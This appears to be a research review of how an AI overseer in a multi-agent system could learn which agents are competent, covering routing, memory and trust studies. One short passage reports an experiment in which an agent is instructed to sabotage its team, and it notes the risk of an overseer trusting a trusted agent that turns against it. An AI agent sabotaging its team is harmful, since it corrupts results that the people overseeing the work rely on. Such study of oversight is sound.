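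Even if an overseer's window is large enough for it to read its whole history before each decision, the model may not draw the right conclusion from that history. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on long inputs and distinguished finding a stated fact from learning a pattern across many observations. In one test, a model reads a long history of rock-paper-scissors games and estimates how often a player will make each move. In another, it reads a chess player's past games and predicts the player's next move in a new position. An overseer faces much the same kind of problem when it works out how good an agent is from hundreds of its outputs.

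In tests by Yen and colleagues, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 found stated facts almost perfectly in inputs of 512,000 tokens. They were much weaker at learning patterns, and many barely beat simple baselines. Performance sometimes improved with more observations up to a moderate length but then fell, even though more observations should make a pattern easier to learn. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B guessed a rule from two examples and ignored the rest of the data. Models released since then may do better. The models were also told not to use code on the tests that involved tracking changes, a restriction an overseer has no reason to accept. A short program can count 80 successes in 100 tasks without error, so the model should judge the outputs and use software to count them.

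The kind of text in the context window may matter more than the amount. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) ran 126,473 trials on five small open models to find out why models make more mistakes with longer inputs. The share of attention that stayed on the relevant passage explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained only 2% to 8%. Attention to the passage fell mainly when the surrounding text resembled it. If larger models behave similarly, an overseer's history is an especially hard case, because twenty agents' tax memos look alike. CoThinker's results are consistent with this. With six agents, it did best when each agent read only two or three of the others' messages, although that test used a small model from 2024.

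### What a database fixes

A directory kept outside the model avoids much of this. Each of the 600 entries needs only two counts, and at about 15 tokens per entry the whole table takes about 9,000 tokens. When a maritime insurance task arrives, software can show the overseer just the 20 entries in that column.

Such a table stores medium levels as reliably as high ones, and it can record exactly how many outputs support an entry, whereas Ülker and Bodemer's participants misjudged their own memories. It can also update automatically. Sundaresan (2026) argues in *Hivemind* that human directories of expertise fail mainly because people have to maintain them and stop when they get busy. Companies already have software that builds such directories automatically from records of who emailed whom and who wrote which documents.

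With pooling, a database can also fill empty entries better than those participants did, because it starts from the agent's record rather than a label. But this works only if the overseer uses the pooled figure, and a language model given an empty entry next to a card describing a "junior assistant" could still rely too much on the card.

The table doesn't ease the limit on reading, since it contains nothing about outputs the overseer skipped. If the overseer wrongly marked a memo as correct, the table also counts it as a success until someone rechecks it. Keeping the original outputs makes rechecking possible, and at roughly four characters per token, all 3,000 would take up only about 24 megabytes.

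The overseer must also look up each request under the right subject. Sundaresan notes that teams working apart develop different names for the same things, so searches fail even when the knowledge exists. If a customer asks about "cover for goods at sea" and the overseer files the request under general contracts, it will miss agent 12's excellent record in maritime insurance.

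## Systems that build capability profiles from the work of their agents

Researchers have already built systems that contain something like this database. How much we can learn from them about an overseer depends mostly on where their evidence came from. If a system learned about its agents from test questions with known answers, its success shows that probes work. A system's success is evidence about incidental exposure only if the agents were doing other work while it learned about them.

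### Profiles from deliberate trials

*SkillOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that consults a written "handbook" much like the directory in the running example. An agent here is a language model together with the tools it may use. The system builds the handbook in four steps:

1. Different agents attempt the same question. The researchers vary which agent handles a particular part of the work, such as searching or writing code, so that some runs succeed and others fail.
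2. A language model compares a successful run with a failed one and describes the ability that made the difference. This description becomes a skill.
3. The system counts each agent's successes and failures on each skill and stores them as a Beta distribution.
4. If agents' results vary widely among the questions under one skill, the system proposes splitting it. If agents' results on two skills look the same, it proposes merging them. A language model reviews these proposals.

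Once the handbook is ready, the orchestrator uses it at every step of a new job. It decides which skills the step requires and how much each one matters, and then scores each agent:

score = weighted average of the agent's success estimates − (cost weight × the agent's usual cost).

For example, suppose a memo requires tax law, with a weight of 0.7, and arithmetic, with a weight of 0.3. Agent 7's estimates for these skills are 0.8 and 0.6, for a weighted average of 0.74. Agent 8's are 0.9 and 0.7, for a weighted average of 0.84. If agent 7 costs 2 cents, agent 8 costs 8 cents and each cent subtracts 0.02, their scores are 0.70 and 0.68, so agent 7 gets the memo. The formula doesn't account for how uncertain the estimates are.

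The researchers used fewer than 50 questions from each dataset to build the handbook, and as many again to choose which parts of it to keep. On seven question-answering datasets, SkillOrchestra was right 47.4% of the time on average. The comparison system, *Router-R1* (2025), was right 41.6% of the time, although its training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) had used 14,000 examples. The largest gain over Router-R1 was 22.5 percentage points, in mathematics. The researchers also tested orchestrators on FRAMES, a set of questions that take many steps of searching and reasoning:

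| Orchestrator | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOrchestra, using the small model Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | $73 |
| ToolOrchestra, trained by reinforcement learning | 76.3% | $93 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | $120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.9% | $758 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.9% | $1,729 |

This is good evidence that a small model with a handbook can assign work better than much larger models without one. It is weaker evidence for the value of knowing which agent is good at what, because the handbook also contains general advice, such as when to stop searching and start writing code. In a test on 100 FRAMES questions, the handbook raised accuracy from 71% to 85%. No version of the test removed only the agents' success estimates, so we don't know how much of the gain came from them.

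The handbook also helped orchestrators that had played no part in building it, so written information substituted for direct experience, as it had in the radio experiments. The researchers built a handbook with Qwen2.5-3B as the orchestrator and gave it to other models. Average accuracy on three datasets rose from 36.5% to 59.8% for Mistral-7B and from 46.5% to 61.3% for the larger Mixtral-8x22B.

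However, all this evidence came from deliberate trials. The first step, in which different agents attempt the same question, also makes it much easier to assign credit. Comparing runs with different agents is close to the rerun that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend for finding the cause of a failure. An overseer that watches ordinary work usually sees only one agent attempt each task, so it has no second run to compare.

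Even with deliberate trials, the entries can rest on little evidence. One sample handbook for mathematics covers about a dozen skills but draws on only 20 trials per model. It scores LLaMA-3.1-70B at 100% on one skill but lists only one example problem for it. The orchestrator reads the handbook as text, and the percentage appears without a count of attempts, so one success in one attempt looks the same as 50 in 50. The handbook also lists the same algebra skill as both a strength and a weakness of Qwen2.5-7B.

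*Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related design that stores a "fingerprint" of each model's ability in four domains at several levels of difficulty, and gives more weight to the domains that matter for the current question. This design also learns from deliberate testing, since it estimates success rates by having a model attempt the same question repeatedly.

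### Routing collapse

The researchers behind SkillOrchestra found that trained orchestrators often kept choosing one option even when others offered a better balance of accuracy and cost. They call this routing collapse. Router-R1 had six models to choose from and could also answer questions itself, but it sent nearly everything to the most expensive model:

| Model | Share of Router-R1's calls | Share of SkillOrchestra's calls |
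|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 98.0% | 15.4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.04% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 11.5% |

Relying on one model isn't always a mistake. On FRAMES, SkillOrchestra itself sent every search to Qwen3-32B, the cheapest model available for searching, and still had the best overall accuracy. To diagnose collapse, a monitor therefore needs evidence about how the neglected agents would have done, not just a count of assignments.

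Collapse resembles the earlier example in which an orchestrator stopped using agent B after one failure. But more exploration won't always prevent collapse, because it can happen even when routers have plenty of evidence about every model.

One cause is that the router has information only about how good each model is overall. *OrcaRouter* (2026) reports a router that normally sent about 32% of requests to its most-used model, DeepSeek-chat, and spread the rest across nine others. With all information about the individual request removed, it sent every request to DeepSeek-chat. An overseer whose directory held only one overall rating per agent would likewise send every task to the same agent.

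Collapse can also happen when one model is the right choice most of the time. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the test requests. Three trained routers did no better than always choosing it, and they almost never identified requests that needed a larger model. This failure reduced accuracy much more on medical questions, where the router's answers were right 39% of the time, although a perfect router could have reached about 83%.

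A third cause is that many models are nearly tied. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, explains that routers learn to predict each model's score but then pick the model with the highest prediction. If two models are almost equally good, a small error in either prediction can reverse the choice. As the budget rises and more models become affordable, these errors increasingly lead the router to choose the strongest and most expensive one.

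Other studies raise doubts about how much a better directory would help. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) examined 12 routers and found that they mostly learned which models were strong in general, not which would answer a particular question correctly. Hard questions were a minority of each test but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between these routers and a perfect one. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), a router designed to avoid several common faults of commercial routers did about as well as choosing at random between two well-chosen models. Even with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty, having more than two models to choose from raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

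These results are discouraging for an overseer whose agents are all general-purpose models with the same tools. An overseer has more to gain from a directory if its agents have different tools or documents, like the departmental agents that Trombino and colleagues tested. It should find out how much its agents differ before it spends much effort on a detailed directory.

### How finely to divide the skills

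The earlier reason for merging domains was that broad domains collect more outputs per entry. *SkillOrchestra* gives a second reason, which would apply even if every entry were accurate. To use a narrow entry, the orchestrator has to recognize which skill a task requires, and a weak orchestrator may get this wrong.

For example, suppose half of the firm's data tasks require logic and half require numerical approximation. Agent X succeeds at 90% of the logic tasks and 50% of the numerical ones, agent Y has the reverse pattern, and agent Z succeeds at 75% of both. If the orchestrator treats all of these as "data processing," it picks Z and succeeds 75% of the time. If it keeps the skills separate and identifies the right one with probability *q*, it succeeds with probability

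0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q.

The narrow skills are therefore better only if *q* is above 62.5%. With them, an orchestrator that is right 90% of the time would succeed on 86% of tasks. One that is right 60% of the time would succeed on only 74%, so it should use the broad skill.

The researchers conclude that weaker orchestrators do better with coarser skills, and their system tests different versions of the handbook to find one that suits each orchestrator. The reasoning is sound, but the published experiment doesn't test the conclusion, because it compared fine and coarse skills with only one orchestrator, Qwen3-8B. That model did better with the fine skills (85.0% against 80.4%), but on 100 questions the difference could easily be due to chance. A proper test would compare fine and coarse skills with both weak and strong orchestrators, to see whether the better choice depends on the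 orchestrator's strength.

The rule for merging skills also needs enough data. With only a few trials per skill, agents' results on two different skills will often look alike by chance. The system could then merge tax law with maritime insurance and lose the entry that made agent 12 worth having.

### Learning during a sequence of tasks

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* tests a setting closer to ordinary work. It describes LLMA-Mem, a memory system for a team of agents that learns as it works through a long sequence of tasks. The researchers ran 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. None of the tasks was chosen to find out what a particular agent could do, and the same work supplied both the results and the lessons for later tasks. But these were benchmark tasks, and every one received a score, which came from an AI judge for coding and research.

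LLMA-Mem stores records of past tasks, reusable strategies drawn from them, and what the researchers call transactive memory, which consists of agent profiles and team patterns. An agent profile lists the agent's specialties, estimated skill at each type of task, history of working with others and overall success rate. A team pattern lists a combination of agents and the types of task it handles well.

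Team patterns could show that two agents work together better or worse than their separate entries in the 600-entry directory suggest. Learning these patterns requires much more evidence, because 20 agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an overseer would never see most of these combinations often enough to judge them.

The way LLMA-Mem scores success could make its profiles misleading. It counts a coding or research task as a success if the average of the scores for the result and the agents' communication is at least 60 out of 100. A team that scores 70 for its program but 45 for communication averages 57.5, so the task counts as a failure. An overseer that wanted to know who writes good programs should record the two scores separately.

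The success rates may also fail to distinguish between members of a team. If the system credits each member with the team's outcome, three agents that do 100 tasks together and succeed at 70 will each have a success rate of 0.70, even if one of them did all the useful work. The system also updates specialties from the record of the task, which could distinguish the agents, but the paper gives no formula for the update.

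LLMA-Mem did better than having no memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and type of task. Most of the gains were small, with a median of about 1.2 points out of 100 and a maximum of 5.9. The researchers also compared three ways of arranging the memory, using one model on the coding tasks:

| Arrangement | Average score over the sequence |
|---|---|
| No memory | 48.0 |
| Private: each agent has its own memory | 49.4 |
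| Shared: all agents use one memory | 48.6 |
| Hybrid: private records of past tasks, shared strategies and team statistics | 46.9 |

The researchers think private memory did best because the coding agents had different roles, so a lesson one agent learned while debugging could mislead another that was planning. That is plausible, but the benefit depended on how often the system turned its records into strategies. When it did this after every 2, 10 or 20 tasks instead of every five, the scores with private memory fell to between 45.1 and 47.3, worse than with no memory.

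None of these experiments isolates the transactive part. Each arrangement changed where several kinds of memory were stored at once, so the comparison can't show whether a team should keep one directory or many. No version removed only the agent profiles and team patterns. According to the paper, the system consults these profiles and patterns when it plans the work and assigns roles, but the agent prompts printed in the paper include only past experiences and strategies.

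Removing the profiles might not have been enough to test the transactive part properly, because a strategy can also specify which agent should do what. One of LLMA-Mem's stored strategies, which had succeeded in 24 of 46 uses, has agent 1 create the first version of a program and agent 2 add the missing functions. The researchers would also have to remove the agents' names from the strategies.

In CoThinker, from *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, the model that writes the shared memory fills in an "expertise directory" with highlights from each agent's latest outputs, without scoring them. An entry might record that an analytical agent flagged three inconsistencies in the data. The highlights come from work the agents are doing anyway, which is very close to incidental exposure.

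The instructions for the expertise directory cover what each agent contributed but not whether it was right. An agent that flagged three inconsistencies that did not exist could get the same entry as one that flagged three real ones. Such a directory could help the team find out who has been working on what, but it could also lead the team to mistake activity for skill.

### Inferring limits without scoring the work

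An overseer may also learn from what an agent leaves to others. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a robot observe how it and an unfamiliar partner complete a shared task and infer what the partner cannot do. The method needs no test questions and no judge of the partner's work.

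Suppose the robot and a person are tidying an apartment, and the person leaves a blanket for the robot to carry. The person may be unable to carry it, or may simply have found it quicker to do something else. The robot considers possible explanations as follows:

1. It guesses a complete set of abilities for the person, such as being able to carry plates but not blankets.
2. It simulates how the two of them would do the task if the guess were right.
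3. It keeps the guess if the simulated run is close enough to what actually happened.
4. After 500 guesses, it estimates the chance that the person has each ability from the share of surviving guesses that include it.

If 100 guesses survive and 10 of them include carrying blankets, the estimated chance that the person can carry one is 10%. The robot adds the surviving guesses from later tasks to the same collection, so its estimates can improve as the two work together.

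With simulated partners in the apartment, the method correctly estimated almost all of the 20 abilities after five tasks. In a cooking game with 10 abilities, it still had 18% to 20% of them wrong after five tasks. A dish can be prepared in many equally good ways, so a partner that never chops an onion may still be able to. When the simulated partner's abilities changed partway through, the method discarded its old estimates and reached an error of about 10%.

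Tisnikar and colleagues then tried the method on 225 recorded cooking games by 15 people, whose abilities the game restricted in one of three ways. The basic method got 46% to 75% of abilities wrong, depending on the restriction (flipping a coin would get 50% wrong). People rarely played the way the simulation predicted, so the method often rejected every guess. An improved version simulated up to 50 ways of playing for each guess and kept the guess if any matched. This reduced the error to between 27% and 39%.

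The improved method's estimates are better but still poor. Under two of the restrictions, players lacked 3 of the 10 abilities, so an observer that assumed they had all 10 would have had an error rate of 30%. The improved method had error rates of 29% and 27%.

The evidence this method uses is much closer to incidental exposure than SkillOrchestra's trials are, but an AI overseer can rarely meet the method's requirements. The robot must know the goal and how the team values different outcomes, and it needs a simulator of the task. An overseer has no simulator that shows how agent 7 would write a tax memo if it did not know the law. The method also assumes that the partner knows both its own abilities and the robot's, and can correct the robot when it chooses the wrong action. The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the researchers say that extending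 the method directly to larger teams is impractical.

As in the simulations by Singh and colleagues, inability is also easier to see here than in a language model, because a partner without an ability tries an action and nothing happens. The method would be more useful for learning which tools and files an agent can use, since an agent without access to a database usually can't fake a change to it if the overseer can inspect it.

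### Storing good work instead of ratings

The shared store of past work in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* works largely without determining which agent is good at what. Kim and colleagues tested it on household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and tasks on copies of ordinary websites (WebArena). Both benchmarks check whether a run succeeded, and only successful runs go into the store.

The store divides each run into stretches of up to five steps and indexes each stretch by its task and starting situation. An agent that needs guidance searches for a similar situation and reads what another agent did next. For example, an agent that has just found a dirty apple might retrieve the steps in which another agent took a dirty apple to the sink and washed it.

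Across 34 language models, the store raised the average success rate on ALFWorld from 47% to 55%. The rate rose to 64% when a second program reordered the search results by likely usefulness. On WebArena, the store raised the rate only from 18% to 20%, and reordering did not raise it further.

An overseer could not build a directory of what each agent does well from this store, because the store leaves out failures. It contains 85 stretches of ALFWorld work by DeepSeek-V3.2 and 12 by GPT-5.4. These counts depend on how many tasks each model attempted, how many steps it took, and how often it succeeded. If one agent succeeds at 10 of 10 tasks and another at 10 of 100, the store could contain the same amount of work from both.

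The results also suggest that a team can sometimes do without a directory. A model's overall capability had little to do with how much its stored work helped others. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. A likely reason is that the benchmark had already checked each run, so a weak model's success could be as useful as a strong model's. If agent 4 once repaired a database correctly, another agent can follow the record of that repair even if agent 4 fails at most other repairs. This helps only when a similar task comes up and someone has verified the original work.

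The program that reorders the results considers the producer's name and 11 public benchmark scores, among other features. On ALFWorld, 7 of its 10 most important features were benchmark scores. Some of these counted against the producer, so the program was not just favoring stronger models. But the scores came from other people's tests, so the program learned to use existing ratings more than it learned ratings of its own.

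The work in the store came partly from existing public runs and partly from training tasks that Kim and colleagues assigned to the models in rotation, so that each model would get every type of task. This is a deliberate trial with an automatic check, and it avoids the bias that arises when an orchestrator gives work only to the models it favors. If the researchers had kept the failures too, the rotation would have given them a fair but small sample for a directory. On ALFWorld, they assigned 355 tasks to 34 models, or about 10 each, spread over six types of chore.

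## Experiments on whether language models learn whom to rely on, and act on it

Most of the systems in the previous section used software to count successes or a developer's instructions to record them. Other researchers have given language models a record of what other agents did and tested whether the models work out whom to rely on. Some have also tested how models use that knowledge, because an overseer with an accurate directory can still use it badly.

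### Judging peers from unmarked answers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to an overseer's problem. A model reads a few earlier questions and the answers that other models (its "peers") gave to each. It then answers a new question after reading the peers' answers to it.

The history does not show which earlier answers were right. For example, one question is about the first day of spring in the United States. Jack picks April 1, Mary April 21, Tony May 21 and George March 21. A model that can answer the question itself can recognize that George is right. If George also did well on the other questions, that is a reason for the model to rely on his answer to a new question that it can't answer itself.

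The first version had two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and five earlier questions. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models on it by rewarding correct final answers. The trained models answered correctly up to 86.5% of the time, but they might have picked whichever answer to the new question looked better, without using the history.

To test whether the models were relying on the peers' records, the researchers swapped which peer was right on the new question only, so the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that always followed the better record would fall from 100% to 0%. When the models could read the peers' reasoning, the swap changed accuracy little. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% in coding. When the models saw only the peers' answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in three of four cases and rose by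 8 in the other. The mathematics percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 questions, in which case a change of 5.4 points would be two questions. None of these changes is close to the drop expected from a model that relied on the record.

The models did rely on their peers, though. When both peers gave wrong answers to the new question, Qwen's math accuracy fell from 86.5% to 48.7% with reasoning shown, and from 73.0% to 5.4% with answers only.

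The remedy was to split the work into two steps:

1. The model reads only the history and writes a profile of the peers, or names the most trustworthy one.
2. The model reads that profile, the new question and the peers' answers to it, but not the original history.

In the first step, the model has not seen the new question, so it cannot judge the peers by how convincing they sound on it. With answers only, the two steps raised Qwen's accuracy in mathematics from 73.0% to 75.7%. Accuracy rose to 81.1% when the researchers also rewarded the model for naming the right peer. When the model read everything at once, the same reward lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers instead of the history.

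An overseer could work in the same order, updating its directory from finished outputs before it looks at the agents' answers to the next task.

### How hard the test was

Larger models could identify the reliable peer without special training. Zhou and colleagues gave them four peers and five earlier questions from either MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, or GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the reliable peer in 85% to 100% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Two smaller models did so in only 40% to 52.5% of cases on GPQA, even after training.

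These figures come from a version in which one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong, which makes the reliable peer easy to find. DeepSeek V3.2 answers 77.5% of GPQA questions correctly by itself. If it just picked the peer that agreed most often with its own answers, it would be certain to choose correctly whenever it got at least three of the five earlier questions right. This would happen about 92% of the time if those questions were as hard as the test questions and its errors were independent. DeepSeek's actual rate was 85% to 90%.

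Real agents differ much less. If one agent succeeds at 90% of tasks and another at 80%, and an overseer sees five correctly marked results from each, the better agent will have more successes only about 49% of the time. They will tie 34% of the time, and the worse agent will be ahead 17% of the time. Entries in the running example are also based on an average of five outputs.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a more natural version with four different models as peers. They used Gemini 3 Flash as the strong peer and much smaller models as the other three, so the gap in ability was still wide. They report final-answer accuracy for this version, but not how often models named the strong peer. The gains were mostly modest. With answers only, GPT-5.2 went from 85.6% without the history to 86.7% with a named peer on MMLU-Pro (one more correct answer out of 90), and from 90.0% to 95.0% on GPQA (two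 more out of 40).

Further tests used two to four peers and two, five or eight earlier questions. The method helped across this range, but the range is small, and each peer had the same reliability on every subject. That uniform reliability is the most important limitation for a directory, because a model could learn that George was reliable from questions it understood and then trust him on one it did not. Agent 12 is excellent at maritime insurance but mediocre at most other subjects, so an overseer that can't judge maritime insurance could not work out agent 12's skill there from its other work.

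Trusting a peer because of its good record can also lower accuracy if the peer becomes less reliable. After Gemini 3 Flash had profiled its peers on MMLU-Pro, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly. When the researchers swapped the peers' reliability, its accuracy dropped to 46.7%, below the 85.6% it achieved alone. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, probably because it checked the trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge. Having the model work out its own answer first and include it in the second step partly helped, raising DeepSeek's accuracy on questions where all four peers were wrong from 45% to 65%. An overseer would face a similar risk if a provider replaced the model behind its most trusted agent.

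### Inferring a teammate's mistakes

Models can also learn about a teammate without being shown its wrong answers. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had four agents play an escape game in which each agent knew one part of a password. An agent could pay a coin to check another part, or it could announce a complete password. A correct password freed the team, while a wrong one killed the agent that announced it. If nobody announced a password, the game eliminated an agent at random, so checking indefinitely was also dangerous.

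Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. The copies never saw the scripted agent's answers, so they could detect its mistakes only indirectly, for example when someone relied on one and died.

Chen compared how often each model checked its teammates with and without memory of earlier games. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks with memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 checks per game without memory and 1.3 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

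After the scripted agent made a single mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at that agent, up from 7.1%. In directory terms, it lowered that agent's entry. The two Claude models lowered every entry, checking the whole team more than they would have with a reliable teammate, without singling out the agent responsible.

The spacing of failures also affected the models' checks. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent. After two failures far apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as with no history. A directory that adds up failures would lead to equal checking in both cases, and one that discounts old results would lead to more checking after the spread-out failures, because the last of them was more recent.

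This is good evidence that capable models can adjust their trust in a teammate based on unmarked work. However, it comes from one scripted teammate in one kind of game, with only five runs per model when the teammate was reliable and ten for each pattern of failures.

### Knowing the expert and using the expert

An overseer with a perfect directory would still have to act on it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, separated these two problems by measuring a team's performance with and without the expert's name. If a higher score is better, then

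identification gap = team's score with the expert's name − team's score without it

leveraging gap = expert's score alone − team's score with the expert's name.

The identification gap is what the team loses because it has not worked out who the expert is, and the leveraging gap is what it loses even when it knows who the expert is.

Teams of four models discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. In three exercises borrowed from psychology, the researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the information behind the correct answer. Two of the exercises were ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and after a fire on a yacht. In the third, teams ranked candidates for student president. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and old by now. The scores are errors, so lower is better:

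| Exercise | Team without the expert's name | Team with the expert's name | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Yacht | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Knowing who the expert was made almost no difference on the moon and yacht exercises, so nearly all of the loss there was a leveraging gap. Discussion itself was not the problem, since the team's error on the moon exercise was 16.2, close to the expert's own, when all four agents had the expert's information.

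Human teams seem to do better. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was, and otherwise usually beat only the average of their members. But the researchers did not test human teams under the same conditions, so the comparison is more reliable evidence of a qualitative difference than of its size.

The transcripts suggest that the models compromised when they should have deferred. In one moon discussion, the expert said a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and student president exercises, teams did worse when their members compromised more and better when they deferred more. These are correlations from about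 30 conversations per exercise, and the pattern for the yacht exercise was not statistically significant.

Simple averaging shows how this can hurt. If the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and three others rank it 5th, the average is 7th, an error of six places. With seven others ranking it 5th, the average would be 6th, an error of seven. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and did find that larger teams fell further behind their expert.

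The same habit may protect a team from sabotage. The researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and instructed it to harm the team, and the team's results hardly changed. If three agents correctly rank an item 13th and a saboteur ranks it 1st, the average is 10th, which is off by three places rather than the saboteur's 12. An overseer that deferred completely to its best-rated agent would lose this protection if that agent turned against it. But the test used only three runs per condition, and because the team had no expert, it doesn't show how a team would choose between a real expert and a saboteur.

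### What the benchmark results add

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the "expert" could change with every question, because it was a model that had answered that particular question correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team without the expert's name | Team with the expert's name | At least one member right |
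|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

The paper reports that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. It gets these figures by comparing teams that did not have the expert's name with the last column, where the best member can be a different model for each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28)/47.5 ≈ 41%. The same team was only one point behind the best single model.

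The last column is also a very demanding standard because it includes lucky guesses. If four agents each guess at random on a four-option question, at least one will be right 68% of the time, but no directory could identify that agent in advance.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that leveraging is the main bottleneck. The psychology exercises support this, but the benchmark results are mixed. Subtracting the columns shows that the identification gap is larger than the leveraging gap on GPQA (7 points versus 5.8), SimpleQA (9 versus 2.3) and MATH-500 (12 versus 4). The leveraging gap is larger only on MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Teams given the expert's name beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

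An overseer might gain more from a much simpler directory that records only which model is best at mathematics, rather than which would be right about a particular question. On MATH-500, sending every question to the best single model would have produced 73.5% correct answers, compared with 63% from a team discussion in which the models weren't told who the expert was.

### Whether a single overseer would compromise too

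Much of the leveraging gap may come from these teams deciding by majority vote, since three agents that partly agreed with the expert could outvote it. An overseer that sends a tax question to agent 7 and uses its answer avoids this problem because it doesn't combine answers. The problem could return if the overseer asked several agents and blended their answers into one report.

Firm instructions can also reduce the problem. On the moon exercise, agents received an automatically improved prompt with an instruction to copy the expert's ranking unless they had very strong reasons not to. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with the expert's own error of 13.6. An overseer's software could go further and pass on the chosen agent's answer unchanged.

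But single models make other mistakes when they decide how much to trust a source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with a prediction from a source whose accuracy the prompt stated. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random is equivalent to random guessing, so its prediction provides no information. The models still shifted substantially toward its answer, even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have led them to rule that answer out. An overseer whose directory listed an agent's accuracy as 0.25 might likewise give that agent's answer too much weight.

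Labels can have a similar effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that four models followed answers labeled as coming from human experts more readily than answers labeled as coming from other language models, including when the answers were wrong. An agent card that mentions training by tax lawyers could therefore influence an overseer more than the agent's record justifies.

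A single decision-maker may also settle on one agent too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model assign each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which succeeded 60% and 50% of the time. The model saw each result and each peer's record so far. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, often even when it was the worse one.

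Choosing the worse peer is understandable here, because telling 60% from 50% reliably takes about 385 outputs from each. The mistake was to stop gathering evidence so soon, as in the earlier example of agents A and B. In later experiments with larger groups, prompting models to balance trying new peers against using good ones often worked worse than choosing peers at random. A selection rule built into the software that gave a bonus to peers whose reliability was still uncertain worked better.

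### Deciding when to rely on a partner

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models make good decisions when they have all the information they need. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or pay for a backup. The prompt states the probabilities and costs, so the best choice can be calculated exactly.

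In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at one it is not. After the first job, the partner gets a software update, which has a 40% chance of making it good or bad at X at random.

Suppose the first job succeeds. The chance that the partner was good at X rises from 70% to

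0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%.

After the possible update, it is 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. That is less than the 3.5 a backup costs, so the model should delegate. If the first job had failed, the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88, and the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should make no difference, just as a result in tax law should not change an entry for database repair if the two skills are unrelated.

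Seven models made the best choice in 80.9% to 99.0% of decisions on average. The table also shows two of the more specific tests:

| Model | Best decisions | Needless tests bought, out of 32 | Chose the work that taught it more, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 5 | 9 |
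| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 21 | 0 |

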